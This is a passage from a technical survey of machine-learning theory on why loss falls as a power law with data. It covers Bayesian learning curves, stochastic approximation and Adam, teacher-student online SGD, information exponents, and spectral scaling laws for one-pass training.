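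Bialek and his co-authors calculate one case in full, learning a smooth probability density on a line, where μ is 1 and the excess falls as n^(−1/2). The learner in effect divides the line into bins, and the number of bins it can resolve grows as √n. They suggest that this class matters whenever a model has too many parameters to reach the asymptotic regime, which is the case in the Chinchilla example.

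If this account is right, sufficiently large models with different architectures should have the same exponent on the same text, and that exponent should change with the text. Some independent evidence about text comes from *Complexity Through Nonextensivity*, which reports a power law in Claude Shannon's experiment on people guessing English text and in later analyses of large collections of writing. But Shannon's readers already knew English, so their results show how prediction improves with more context, which need not have the same exponent as learning from more documents.

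These accounts can all be true, since a power law in the data could appear in a network as many directions or many transitions. But they all assume an efficient Bayesian learner, and small models trained for a long time do not behave like one. Under the 2024 re-fit, the loss of a model with 100 million parameters still falls by 0.09 nats per token between 100 billion and 500 billion tokens.

A Bayesian learner could do much better. Storing the final network at 16 bits per weight takes 1.1 billion nats. If a learner starts with equal belief in every such network, its total loss is therefore at most 1.1 billion nats above the final network's, or an average of 0.011 nats per token over the first 100 billion tokens. The fitted excess loss over the final network is at least eight times as large throughout. The Chinchilla formula is less accurate at such extreme ratios of tokens to parameters,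 but the slopes that Videau and colleagues measured also depend only weakly on model size. Much of the slow improvement in small models must therefore come from the optimizer, and exact equations for stochastic gradient descent can produce power laws without a posterior.

### Learning capacity

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, measured how the test loss of real networks changes with the number of samples. They define the learning capacity as

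C(N) = −N² dU/dN,

where N is now the number of samples and U is the average test loss. If U is a constant plus λ/N, then C equals λ at every N, and we don't need to know the constant. If the excess is bN^(−β) with β below 1, then C is βbN^(1−β), which keeps growing. A plateau in C would therefore support the theory's prediction.

For each of about 15 sample sizes, they trained 100 networks on different subsets of the data and from different random seeds. Small errors in U become large errors in its slope, so they fitted a smooth curve before differentiating. These are the capacities at the largest sample sizes, which were 50,000 for the images and 2 million for the text:

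| Network | Data | Weights | Learning capacity | Share of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST digits | 78,902 | 609 ± 560 | 0.8% |
| LeNet | MNIST digits | 43,746 | 231 ± 204 | 0.5% |
| ALLCNN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 262,238 | 4,571 ± 1,700 | 1.7% |
| Wide-ResNet | CIFAR-10 photographs | 298,542 | 5,805 ± 1,145 | 1.9% |
| Recurrent network | WikiText-2 | 13.5 million | 5,777 ± 1,151 | 0.04% |
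| LSTM | WikiText-2 | 14.0 million | 14,762 ± 2,345 | 0.1% |

The capacity levelled off at large N for most of these networks, but not for ALLCNN or the LSTM, one of the two language models. Networks with a lower capacity tended to have a lower test loss on the image tasks, but capacity and test loss were almost unrelated on the text.

The plateaus are weak evidence for λ/n. The fitted curve for C was a sigmoid in log N, which always levels off eventually. A polynomial fit gave similar values, but estimates of C from SGLD sampling, which is closer to the Bayesian theory, were much higher and did not level off for CIFAR-10.

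If λ were 5,805 for the Wide-ResNet, the excess loss at 50,000 photographs would be 0.12. The measured test loss was 0.43, so the other 0.31 would have to be a plateau that remained however many photographs the network saw. If the loss instead approached zero, the same slope would correspond to a local exponent of 0.27, close to the original Chinchilla value. Training on more photographs would distinguish the two cases.

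The image networks also made 200 passes over their data, and all of them except LeNet had fewer samples than weights, so their small capacities may not carry over to pretraining. The same definition gives a capacity of 64 billion for the original Chinchilla fit and 38 billion for the re-fit, or 91% and 55% of the number of parameters. Both are above the ceiling of d/2, and under both formulas, capacity would keep growing with more data.

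## Stochastic approximation: online training as a noisy differential equation

The Bayesian learning curve describes a learner that updates a whole distribution over parameters. Stochastic approximation, a branch of probability theory that dates from 1951, starts from the kind of update that training uses. It requires only a stream of noisy gradients, not a posterior or a fixed data set.

### The Robbins–Monro iteration

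Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, wanted to find the input x at which an experiment's average result equals a target α. The experimenter sees only one noisy result y_i at each chosen input x_i. For example, x could be a dose and α the share of subjects who should respond to it. Their rule is

x_(i+1) = x_i + η_i (α − y_i),

which lowers the input after a result above the target and raises it after one below. If the average result is the gradient of the population loss, the target is zero and y_i is a minibatch gradient from fresh data, this becomes the plain training update with learning rate η_i.

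Robbins and Monro prove that x_i converges to the solution if the results are bounded, the average result increases with x, and the step sizes satisfy two conditions:

Σ η_i = ∞ and Σ η_i² < ∞.

The first condition lets the parameter move any distance. Suppose the loss is w²/2, w starts at 1, and the step sizes are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Successive steps leave on average 3/4, 8/9, 15/16, … of the remaining distance to the minimum at 0. The product of all these factors is 1/2, so on average w never gets past the halfway point. The second condition limits the noise, because in this example independent gradient errors with variance σ² add at most σ² Σ η_i² to the variance of w. Step sizes of 1/i meet both conditions, but a constant learning rate fails the second.

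### From small steps to a differential equation

Ljung (1976), in *Analysis of Recursive Stochastic Algorithms*, showed that a differential equation describes the long-run behaviour of such iterations. For training on fresh data, the argument runs as follows:

1. Measure training time by the sum of the learning rates so far, τ = η_1 + … + η_k, instead of the number of steps.
2. Write each minibatch gradient as ∇L(w) plus an error with mean zero.
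3. Take a stretch of training that is short enough for w to change little but long enough to contain many minibatches. The change in w is then about −∇L(w) times the elapsed τ, plus a weighted sum of errors.
4. The errors largely cancel. At a constant learning rate η, one unit of τ contains 1/η steps, so the errors add up to about √η times the size of a single error. For η = 0.0001, that is 1%.
5. Without the errors, the update is the standard numerical approximation to

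dw/dτ = −∇L(w).

This equation is called gradient flow. Ljung's proofs also cover observations that depend on one another and on earlier parameters. Instead of requiring the squared steps to have a finite sum, he requires this only of some power of the steps, so steps of i^(−0.3) qualify.

Benaïm's *Dynamics of stochastic approximation algorithms* (1999) gives a sharper version, which *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)* (2019) restates. It restarts the differential equation from the current weights at the beginning of a window of any fixed length in τ. If the weights and the variance of the noise stay bounded and the two Robbins–Monro conditions hold, the largest gap within the window between the equation's solution and the path of the weights goes to zero as training continues. The restart is necessary because a small early error can send the weights into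 a different valley from the original solution.

### Where the path ends

If the critical points of the loss are isolated, Ljung's theorems imply that the weights either converge to a local minimum or go to infinity. Noise pushes the weights off saddles. But the minima of singular models form curves and surfaces, so they are not isolated.

Tadić (2009), in *Convergence and Convergence Rate of Stochastic Gradient Search*, removes this restriction with the Łojasiewicz inequality. Near a critical point, the inequality bounds the difference between the loss and its value at that point by a constant times |∇L|^μ, for some μ above 1 and at most 2. Every analytic loss satisfies it, and Watanabe's theory also assumes an analytic loss. If the weights stay bounded and the noise averages out fast enough, the weights converge to a single critical point with probability one.

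However, the weights may not stay bounded. Dereich and Jentzen (2026) observe in *Central limit theorem for the averaged Adam optimizer* that gradient flow and the usual optimizers seem to diverge to infinity in deep networks. Weight decay can prevent this, but it also changes the function that the optimizer minimizes.

A constant learning rate weakens the conclusion further. *Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives the theorem, which is part of a line of work by Ljung and by Harold Kushner and co-workers. If the rate is small enough, the weights' whole path over a fixed stretch of τ follows the differential equation closely with high probability, but the weights keep fluctuating and never settle.

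### One pass at a regular minimum

At a regular minimum, a learner that sees each example once can match the Bayesian learning curve. Bottou and Le Cun, in *Large Scale Online Learning*, multiply the i-th gradient by 1/i and by a matrix that approaches H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian at the minimum w*. After n examples, the average squared distance from w* is about

tr(H⁻¹ G H⁻¹)/n,

where G is the average of each example's gradient at w* times its own transpose. Weighting the squared distance by H/2 converts it to excess loss, which gives tr(G H⁻¹)/(2n). If the model contains the true distribution, G equals H and the excess loss is d/(2n). This is λ/n with the regular value λ = d/2.

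Bottou and Le Cun explain the match by tracking how the batch solution, the exact minimum of the empirical loss, changes with each new example. The n-th example moves this minimum by about −(1/n) H⁻¹ times the gradient on that example, which is almost the same rule the online learner follows. In an experiment with a single artificial neuron and 20 inputs, one pass with approximate second-order steps gave nearly the same test error as a full batch method on the same number of examples.

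Averaging the weights over the run is as efficient as using the inverse Hessian, which nobody can compute for a language model. Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky showed this in 1992. With step sizes of i^(−ν), for ν between 1/2 and 1, the error of the average shrinks as n^(−1/2), faster than the n^(−ν/2) rate for the last weights.

The earlier example of estimating a normal mean shows why averaging works. The update is w_(i+1) = w_i − η(w_i − x_i). Adding up all n updates and rearranging gives

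average of w = average of x − (final w − initial w)/(ηn).

With η = 0.01 and a million samples, the last term is about 0.00001, much smaller than the sample mean's error of 0.001. The averaged weight therefore has an excess loss of about 1/(2n). The last weight's excess loss is 5,000 times as large.

So a λ/n curve is possible without a posterior and with a single pass through the data, but a learning rate poorly matched to the curvature can prevent it. With steps of 1/i and no preconditioning matrix, the 1/n rate requires every curvature to exceed 1/2. In a direction with a smaller curvature κ, the excess loss falls as n^(−2κ), so κ = 0.1 gives an exponent of 0.2. Training on a million samples then removes only about three quarters of the initial distance to the minimum in that direction. An optimizer can therefore produce a small scaling exponent even at a regular minimum.

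### Degeneracy as slowness

In the Bayesian theory, degeneracy makes learning cheaper because it lowers λ. In gradient flow, it makes learning slower. Compare the losses w²/2 and w⁴/4, starting from w = 1. For the quadratic loss, w = e^(−τ) and the loss reaches a level e when τ = ½ log(1/(2e)). For the quartic loss, dw/dτ = −w³, so

w = 1/√(2τ + 1),

and the loss reaches e when τ = 1/(4√e) − 1/2.

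| Target loss | Time for w²/2 | Time for w⁴/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.0001 | 4.3 | 24.5 |
| 0.000001 | 6.6 | 249.5 |

The quartic loss falls as τ^(−2), which matches Tadić's general bound of τ^(−μ/(2−μ)) with μ = 4/3. More generally, the loss w^(2k) has λ = 1/(2k) and falls as τ^(−1/(1−2λ)) when k is at least 2. In one dimension, the loss therefore falls more slowly when λ is smaller.

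This relationship fails with more than one weight. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the loss is a²b²/2 when the true function is zero. Gradient flow from (a, b) = (2, 1) ends at (√3, 0), and the loss falls as e^(−6τ). Gradient flow from (1, 1) approaches the origin, and the loss falls only as τ^(−2), even though λ is 1/2 at both endpoints.

Degeneracy also changes which learning-rate schedule works best. A model that predicts a normal distribution with mean w²/√2 and variance 1 has loss w⁴/4 when the true mean is zero. The table compares this model with the ordinary normal-mean model after a million samples. The optimizer's values for the quartic loss come from the noiseless flow.

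| Learner | Excess loss, quadratic | Excess loss, quartic |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, λ/n | 0.0000005 | 0.00000025 |
| Learning rate 1/i | 0.0000005 | 0.00028 |
| Constant learning rate 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0000000006 |

Steps of 1/i are ideal for the quadratic loss, but they add up to only 14.4 units of τ after a million samples, far too few for the quartic. The constant rate gives 10,000 units, and it leaves no noise floor at the quartic minimum because the gradient of every example is zero at w = 0. It even outperforms the Bayesian learner there, which is possible because the Bayesian learner's advantage holds only on average over the prior. If a network has both quadratic and quartic directions, no single schedule of this sort suits all of them.

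### What changes with Adam

Most language model training uses more elaborate updates than plain gradient descent. Adam, the basis of AdamW, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, then divides the first by the square root of the second. The differential equation method still works, but the equation has a different right-hand side. Dereich and Jentzen use the "Adam vector field", which is Adam's average step when the weights stay fixed and the minibatches vary.

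A zero of this field need not be a critical point of the loss. In *Adam symmetry theorem*, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025) study the loss |w − x|², where x takes one of two values at random. When the learning rate shrinks suitably to zero, Adam converges to the minimizer if and only if the two values are equally likely.

An extreme version of Adam, with no memory and one example per batch, shows the cause because its steps depend only on the sign of the gradient. Suppose x is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. The minimizer is the mean, 0.1, but when w is between 0 and 1, nine steps in ten move it down, so it settles near the median, 0.

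This displacement is probably small in pretraining. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, Dereich and colleagues bound it by a constant times (1 − β₂)/M for large enough batches, where M is the batch size and β₂ controls how long past squared gradients affect Adam's steps. With the common choice of β₂ = 0.95 and a batch of 4,096 sequences, (1 − β₂)/M is about 0.00001, though the constant is unknown for a real network. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) also finds a leading correction of order 1 − β₂.

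Dereich and Jentzen prove that if Adam converges to a regular zero of its field, the average of its weights approaches that zero with an error of order n^(−1/2). Averaging removes the noise but not the displacement, so the excess loss does not have to keep falling toward 0 as d/(2n). The theorem also assumes that Adam converges, but the Adam vector field need not be the gradient of any loss, and *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* notes that stochastic approximation can follow cycles when no function decreases along the flow.

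The theorem's average includes every step from some fixed step onwards. In the simulations that Dereich and Jentzen cite, equally weighted averages over the whole run improved on the unaveraged optimizers only for strongly convex problems. In deep networks, averaging the last 1,000 steps often helped, as did giving more weight to recent steps. NVIDIA likewise averaged checkpoints over a limited window.

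Adam can also speed up convergence to degenerate minima. *Sharp higher order convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2025) proves that, with exact gradients, Adam converges near a regular minimum as fast as gradient descent with momentum. If the curvatures range from 1 to 10,000, the distance to the minimum shrinks by about 2% per step, compared with 0.02% for plain gradient descent. Near a quartic minimum, noiseless Adam's steps do not shrink in proportion to the gradient, because Adam divides the gradient by its recent size. In pretraining, minibatch gradients are mostly noise, so Adam divides mainly by the size of the noise, and this advantage should be smaller.

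### Warmup, decay and a fixed end

The convergence theorems assume that training continues forever with a shrinking learning rate, but a pretraining run follows a fixed schedule and then stops. If its learning rates add up to T, gradient flow has made little progress in directions with curvature well below 1/T. For Adam, the relevant curvature is measured after rescaling the weights.

For finite runs, researchers often keep the noise in the equation, which makes it a stochastic differential equation. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) presents one that approximates Adam "in the first-order weak sense", meaning that over a fixed stretch of training, its error in average quantities is at most proportional to the learning rate.

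*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) uses such an equation to predict the whole loss curve of a regression model under different learning-rate schedules. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026) explains that one part of the loss comes from the signal still to be learned, and another from minibatch noise, whose effect gradually fades. Noise added u units of τ ago keeps a weight of (u + 1)^(−(2−1/b)), where b is smaller for models with higher capacity. For b = 2, noise from 99 units ago has a thousandth of its original weight. The drop in loss after a cut in the learning rate, described earlier, is therefore gradual.

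Several recent experiments test this description on neural networks:

- *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) trained a language model with about 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. A law fitted to a cosine schedule and one other schedule accurately predicted the loss curve under warmup-stable-decay, both for Adam and for SignSGD, which uses only the signs of gradients.
- *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared methods that control the size of the weights differently. Replacing the nominal learning rate with an effective one, both in τ and in the noise term, allowed a law fitted without one method, Hyperball, to transfer to it.
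- *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) combined gradient flow with a simple noise correction. It closely predicted the loss curves of transformers trained on synthetic images, across schedules, model sizes and run lengths.

This evidence about real training curves is stronger than the evidence for the λ/n formula, and none of it requires convergence. But the laws contain constants that researchers fit to earlier runs, and they predict only the loss, so two networks could follow the same curve and learn different internal solutions.

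### Which minimum training reaches

The convergence theorems don't give the odds of different regions, as free energies do for the posterior. In the earlier example with minima A and B, gradient flow that starts in A's basin of attraction converges to A even when the posterior favours B. To predict the outcome from a random start, we would need to know the probability of starting in each basin, which nobody knows for a large network.

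In the two-weight network, a² − b² stays constant along gradient flow, so the starting weights determine the endpoint. If the starting weights are independent standard normal draws, about 2% of runs end within 0.1 of the origin, which is the most degenerate point. By contrast, if a Bayesian learner uses the same distribution as its prior and sees a million samples, about 38% of the posterior has both weights within 0.1 of zero, ignoring sampling noise.

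Minibatch noise can reverse this result. With one example per step, each update multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r²x², where r is the prediction error and x the input. If rx has a mean square of 1 and η is 0.01, a² − b² halves about every 7,000 steps, and the network drifts towards the origin. The effect takes about 1/η units of τ to appear, so the differential equation does not capture it over any fixed interval of τ as η goes to zero. If the squared learning rates have a finite sum, as Robbins and Monro require, the drift normally stops before it reaches the origin. The learning-rate schedule can therefore determine which minimum the network reaches, even when all have the same loss.

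## Exact equations for large networks trained on fresh data

The differential-equation limit keeps the number of parameters fixed while the learning rate goes to zero, so the number of examples per parameter grows without bound. Language models are trained on about 20 to several hundred tokens per parameter. When the number of examples is comparable to the dimension, the limit leaves out two effects.

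One is accumulated noise. Suppose each input has d random coordinates of typical size 1, so its squared length is about d, and the learning rate is η/d. Each example then adds noise of squared length about η²/d to the weights. After d examples the total is about η², however large d is.

The other effect comes from the starting point. In d dimensions, a random unit vector has a correlation of only about 1/√d with any fixed target direction. The population gradient there can be so weak that noise dominates for most of the run, which makes gradient flow a poor approximation. Theories of large networks capture both effects by letting the dimension and the number of examples grow together.

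### A student network learning from a teacher

Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, derived equations of this kind for a two-layer "student" network trained to imitate a fixed "teacher" network of the same design. The student has K hidden units with weight vectors J_1, …, J_K, and its output is the sum of g(J_i · ξ) over the units, where ξ is the input and g is an S-shaped activation function. The teacher has M hidden units with weight vectors B_1, …, B_M. Each training step uses a new random input and the teacher's output for it.

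The student has Kd weights, but a much smaller set of numbers, called overlaps, describes its progress:

- Q_ik = J_i · J_k, between two student units;
- R_in = J_i · B_n, between a student unit and a teacher unit.

With three hidden units in each network, Q and R contain 15 distinct overlaps, whatever d is. These are enough to determine the average error and the average update when d is large. The signals x_i = J_i · ξ and y_n = B_n · ξ are then sums of many independent terms, so they are jointly normal, and their covariances are Q, R and the fixed overlaps between teacher units.

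If we measure time by α, the number of examples divided by d, the equations are

dR_in/dα = η ⟨δ_i y_n⟩,

dQ_ik/dα = η ⟨δ_i x_k + δ_k x_i⟩ + η² ⟨δ_i δ_k⟩.

The brackets denote averages over inputs, and δ_i is the teacher's output minus the student's, multiplied by the slope of g at x_i. Saad and Solla give explicit formulas for all these averages in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*. The terms proportional to η describe gradient flow, and the η² term describes the accumulated noise. For large K, this noise makes the perfect solution unreachable once η exceeds about 5.4/K.

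Saad and Solla solved the equations for K = M = 3 and η = 0.1. The student's error falls quickly to a plateau. For small η, the equations give a plateau error of 0.0203, compared with 0.5 for a student that always outputs zero. On the plateau, every student unit has the same overlap, about 0.26, with every teacher unit, so the student has learned only what the teacher's units have in common. Eventually each student unit specializes in one teacher unit and the error falls towards zero.

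The plateau surrounds an unstable critical point. Small differences between the overlaps grow by a factor of e every 21.7/η units of α, which is every 217 examples per input dimension when η = 0.1. Random initial weights give differences of about 1/√d. With a million input dimensions, these differences take roughly seven such periods, or about 1,500 examples per input dimension, to become large. Halving the learning rate doubles the length of the plateau, whereas the critical sample size of a Bayesian phase transition doesn't depend on a learning rate.

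The same network also specializes at equilibrium. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* analyses a student in equilibrium at inverse temperature β on a fixed set of examples. With three or more hidden units, the student jumps to the specialized solution at a critical number of examples, which is proportional to dK/β for large K. After the jump, its error falls as a power of the number of examples, whereas the online learner's error falls exponentially. The teacher's outputs contain no noise, so the online learner's gradient noise vanishes along with its error, while a student at a fixed temperature keeps fluctuating.

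Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved that the equations are correct for large d. Over any fixed range of α, the expected error in the overlaps is at most a constant divided by √d. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a fixed number of hidden units, and a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU.

They also studied students with more units than the teacher. If the teacher's answers contain noise of variance σ² and only the first layer learns, the final error for small η is

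σ²η/(2π) × (L + M/√3),

where L is the number of extra units. A five-unit student of a two-unit teacher therefore ends with 3.6 times the error of a two-unit student. In the Bayesian theory, the cost of extra units is part of λ/n and shrinks with more data. Here it is proportional to the learning rate and never shrinks unless the rate does.

### The information exponent

How long the early search for the target direction takes depends on how strongly the loss responds to a small correlation with it. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, made this precise for problems with one unknown direction, such as learning a single artificial neuron. The labels are f(z) plus noise, where z is the component of a normally distributed input along the unknown direction. The learner knows f and updates its estimate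 of the direction, a unit vector, with one fresh example per step.

The population loss depends only on m, the correlation between the learner's vector and the true direction. The information exponent k is the lowest positive power of m that appears when we expand the loss around m = 0. For the neuron, we can find k by writing f as a sum of Hermite polynomials (1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on), which are uncorrelated when z is a standard normal variable. Then k is the lowest degree among the nonconstant polynomials in the sum. For example, z³ has k = 1 because it equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, but z³ − 3z has k = 3.

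| k | Example of f | Examples needed by online SGD | Value for d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | d | 1,000 |
| 2 | z² | d log d | 6,900 |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | d² | 1 million |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | d³ | 1 billion |

These values omit constant factors, and the guarantee that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) succeeds requires up to two further factors of log d. For k of 3 or more, the general formula is d^(k−1). The argument runs as follows:

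1. Let the learning rate be δ/d. Ignoring constants, each example raises m by (δ/d) m^(k−1) on average and adds noise of size δ/d.
2. Without noise, m would take about d^(k/2)/δ examples to grow from its starting value of 1/√d to a substantial size.
3. Over T examples, the noise adds up to about δ√T/d. To avoid overwhelming the starting correlation, this must stay below about 1/√d, so δ²T can be at most about d.
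4. Combining the two conditions gives δ ≈ d^(1−k/2) and T ≈ d^(k−1).

For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the starting correlation is about 0.03. The signal in one example is proportional to 0.03², so it is about a thousandth of the noise. The largest safe δ is also about 0.03. Without noise, the search would take 31,600/0.03, or about a million, examples.

Once m is substantial, the rest of the learning needs only about d examples, so almost all the data goes into the search. In simulations with 3,000 inputs and f(z) = z³ − 3z, Ben Arous and colleagues trained on 90 million examples from random starts, and the search used most of them. Runs that started at m = 0.5 converged quickly and closely followed gradient flow. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries (2026)* proves a lower bound of about d^(k−1) steps for ordinary SGD, which does not restrict the weights to unit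 length.

### What a posterior could learn from the same examples

A Bayesian learner needs far less data. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) proves that a brute-force search over directions finds the right one to any fixed accuracy from a number of examples proportional to d, whatever k is. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) calculates the exact error of the ideal Bayesian learner when the number of examples is a fixed multiple of d.

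In the example with k = 3 and d = 1,000, let f(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6, so that the signal and the noise both have variance 1. The model is regular at the true direction, with λ = 999/2, so after 10,000 examples the Bayesian learner's excess loss is about λ/n = 0.05 nats. Online SGD has by then seen only about a hundredth of the examples it needs, so its excess loss is still close to 1 nat, the value for a learner with no correlation to the target.

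The Bayesian learner's advantage comes from computation, since both learners saw the same 10,000 examples. A brute-force search must compare a number of directions that grows exponentially with d, whereas online SGD computes one gradient per example and then discards the example. Sometimes much less computation than a brute-force search is enough. In *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) trained a network on the target z³ − 3z with d = 5,000 and batches of 15,000 examples. Two gradient steps on the same batch produced a clear correlation with the target direction, but the network learned nothing when each step used a fresh batch, although it saw more data.

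Reusing a batch works because the first step moves the weights by an amount that depends on each example's label, y. The second update on the same example therefore contains powers such as y² and y³. For the target z³ − 3z, y is uncorrelated with z, but y³ is correlated with it, so cubing the labels lowers the information exponent from 3 to 1.

*From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) shows that this depends on the learning rate. If the first step on each batch is too small, the higher powers of y are negligible and the requirement returns to d^(k−1). If f² has an information exponent of 1 or 2, a similar benefit is possible without reusing data, by updating the second layer at a high learning rate before updating the first layer. So a single pass through the data does not by itself make a learner waste most of it.

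Some of the gap may be impossible to close efficiently. Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent, k*, as the lowest information exponent achievable by transforming the labels. Two broad classes of efficient algorithm need at least about d^(k*/2) examples, and k* can be arbitrarily large. When k* is large, the posterior contains information that no known efficient method can extract from d examples. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps (2026)* finds that large gaps also occur at low signal-to-noise ratios, even when k* is 2.

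All these results use unstructured, normally distributed inputs, which are a hard case. Text has strong correlations, and *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) cites work in which correlated inputs lower the effective information exponent.

### Networks as wide as their inputs

Saad and Solla's equations require a small number of hidden units. Zhou and colleagues study student and teacher networks whose width grows in proportion to the input dimension d, so the numbers of weights and overlaps both grow as d². They track the distribution of the overlaps instead of each overlap individually.

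Training then has distinct stages. The student learns the linear part of the teacher's function after about d/η examples and the quadratic part after about d²/η. Up to this point, the overlaps between student and teacher units stay small and approximately normally distributed, and a few equations predict the loss accurately. Individual units specialize only later, at a time that depends on r, the lowest degree above 2 in the activation function's Hermite expansion (3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU). If the learning rate is small enough to control the noise, specialization takes about d^r/(log d)^(r−2) examples.

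Ignoring logarithms, a network with P weights trained by online SGD therefore needs about P^1.5 examples to specialize with tanh activations and P² with ReLU. In analyses of the ideal Bayesian learner, the corresponding transitions occur when the number of examples is proportional to P. A fixed ratio of examples to parameters, as in the Chinchilla guidance, would be enough for the posterior to specialize at any network size, but online SGD would eventually need more as networks grow.

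The gap was smaller in experiments. With η fixed at 0.1 and widths up to 560, specialization times followed the prediction for noiseless training, about P^1.25 for r = 3 and P^1.5 for r = 4. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to "quadratic shielding", in which the linear and quadratic parts the student has already learned keep correcting the effects of noise. Their derivation assumes this correction, but measurements of how the overlaps drift support it. The theory also predicts a failure specific to ReLU-like functions. Around the time of specialization, some student units align with the exact opposite of a teacher unit, and the student stays stuck at an imperfect solution.

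### Scaling exponents from the spectrum of the data

One-pass SGD can also produce the small scaling exponents of language models. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, prove this for a linear model under these assumptions:

- The inputs are normally distributed, and the variance of the i-th component is i^(−a), with a above 1.
- The target is a linear function of the input plus noise. Its coefficients are random, with the same variance in every direction.
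- The model sees M random combinations of the input components and has one weight for each.
- Training makes one pass over n examples, and the learning rate halves at regular intervals.

Up to constants and factors of log n, the excess over the noise is then

M^(−(a−1)) + n^(−(a−1)/a).

The data exponent is (a − 1)/a, which is always below 1. Its value follows from how fast the network learns in each direction. The curvature in direction i is proportional to i^(−a), so n steps at a fixed learning rate learn roughly the first n^(1/a) directions. The remaining directions contribute the sum of i^(−a) over larger i, which is proportional to n^(−(a−1)/a). Noise in the learned directions adds about n^(1/a)/n, which has the same exponent, so it doesn't change the law.

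Lin and colleagues checked the formula in simulations, fitting the exponents as in the Chinchilla study:

| a | Data exponent, predicted | Data exponent, fitted | Model exponent, predicted | Model exponent, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 | 1.07 |

In this model, a Bayesian learner with the same curvatures has the same loss exponent as SGD, because it also learns roughly n^(1/a) directions, as in the earlier account of a running coefficient λ(n) that keeps growing. A small exponent is therefore not evidence that SGD has failed to reach equilibrium.

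The formula has only one free parameter, so it can be tested against language models. The original Chinchilla fit gave a data exponent of 0.28, which requires a = 1.39 and predicts a model exponent of 0.39, fairly close to the fitted value of 0.34. The re-fit gave a data exponent of 0.37, which requires a = 1.59 and predicts a model exponent of 0.59, but the re-fitted value was only 0.35. The simplest version of the theory therefore does not fit the better estimates.

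A more general version has a second parameter. In the model of Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, the target's i-th coefficient is i^(−b), and there is no label noise. The part of the loss that reflects unlearned directions falls with exponent

1 + (2b − 1)/a,

which is below 1 only if b is below 1/2. Setting b = 0 gives the formula of Lin and colleagues. With a = 1.4, the exponent is 0.29 for b = 0 and 0.64 for b = 0.25, so the same inputs can have different exponents for different targets.

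Paquette and colleagues also include the gradient noise and the distortion caused by the model's random combinations of inputs. Different terms determine the best way to divide computation between model size and training time, depending on a and b. For a large region of a and b values, the best model size grows as the square root of the computation, which agrees with the Chinchilla guidance. An earlier analysis of a similar model by Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan used gradient flow, which leaves out gradient noise.

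With a day of computation on one A100 processor, the measured exponents in this simple model were still changing with scale, so exponents fitted to other training runs may not hold at larger scales either.

The learning-rate schedule can change the exponent too. Suppose the unlearned signal falls as (ηn)^(−s) under a constant rate η, while gradient noise leaves an error proportional to η. The best constant rate balances these terms by scaling as n^(−s/(1+s)), which *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* uses in its experiments. The loss then falls with exponent s/(1 + s) instead of s, so an s of 0.37 gives only 0.27. Lowering the rate late in training can avoid most of this slowdown. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws (2026)* studies the best schedules in such models, which include power-law decay and warmup-stable-decay. *Scaling Laws for Dynamic Mini-Batch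 SGD in Sketched Linear Regression (2026)* extends the theory to changing batch sizes, which affect only the noise terms when the number of updates is fixed.

Tests on real networks are less direct. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws (2026)* gives each domain of the training data its own power-law spectrum and derives a law for mixtures of domains. A language model trained on a mixture chosen with the fitted law had a lower loss on Pile-CC, a collection of web text, than one trained on a mixture chosen with an earlier law. Lin and colleagues also suggest that repeating data increases the noise error, which would explain why Muennighoff and colleagues needed a more complicated law for training over several epochs.

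A stricter test would predict the exponent from the measured spectrum of a language model's features, instead of fitting the exponent to training runs. Even if the prediction succeeded, the linear models would not explain how a language model learns its features, because their own features are fixed, unlike those of the student networks, which have to be learned.

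## Gradient descent as approximate sequential Bayesian filtering

Single-epoch training processes a stream of examples and keeps only the current weights. A Bayesian learner can process the same stream in the same way, by filtering: updating a distribution over an unknown quantity as each observation arrives. For a fixed parameter w, the posterior after one example becomes the prior for the next:

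posterior_n(w) ∝ posterior_(n−1)(w) × p(x_n|w).

Applying this rule n times multiplies the original prior by all n likelihoods, which gives the same posterior as conditioning on the whole data set at once. The learner can therefore discard each example after using it. Exact Bayesian learning takes only one epoch, because a second would count the same evidence twice.

The posterior is hard to store because it is a function of every weight in the network. Practical methods store an approximation, usually a Gaussian, and their updates then resemble gradient descent.

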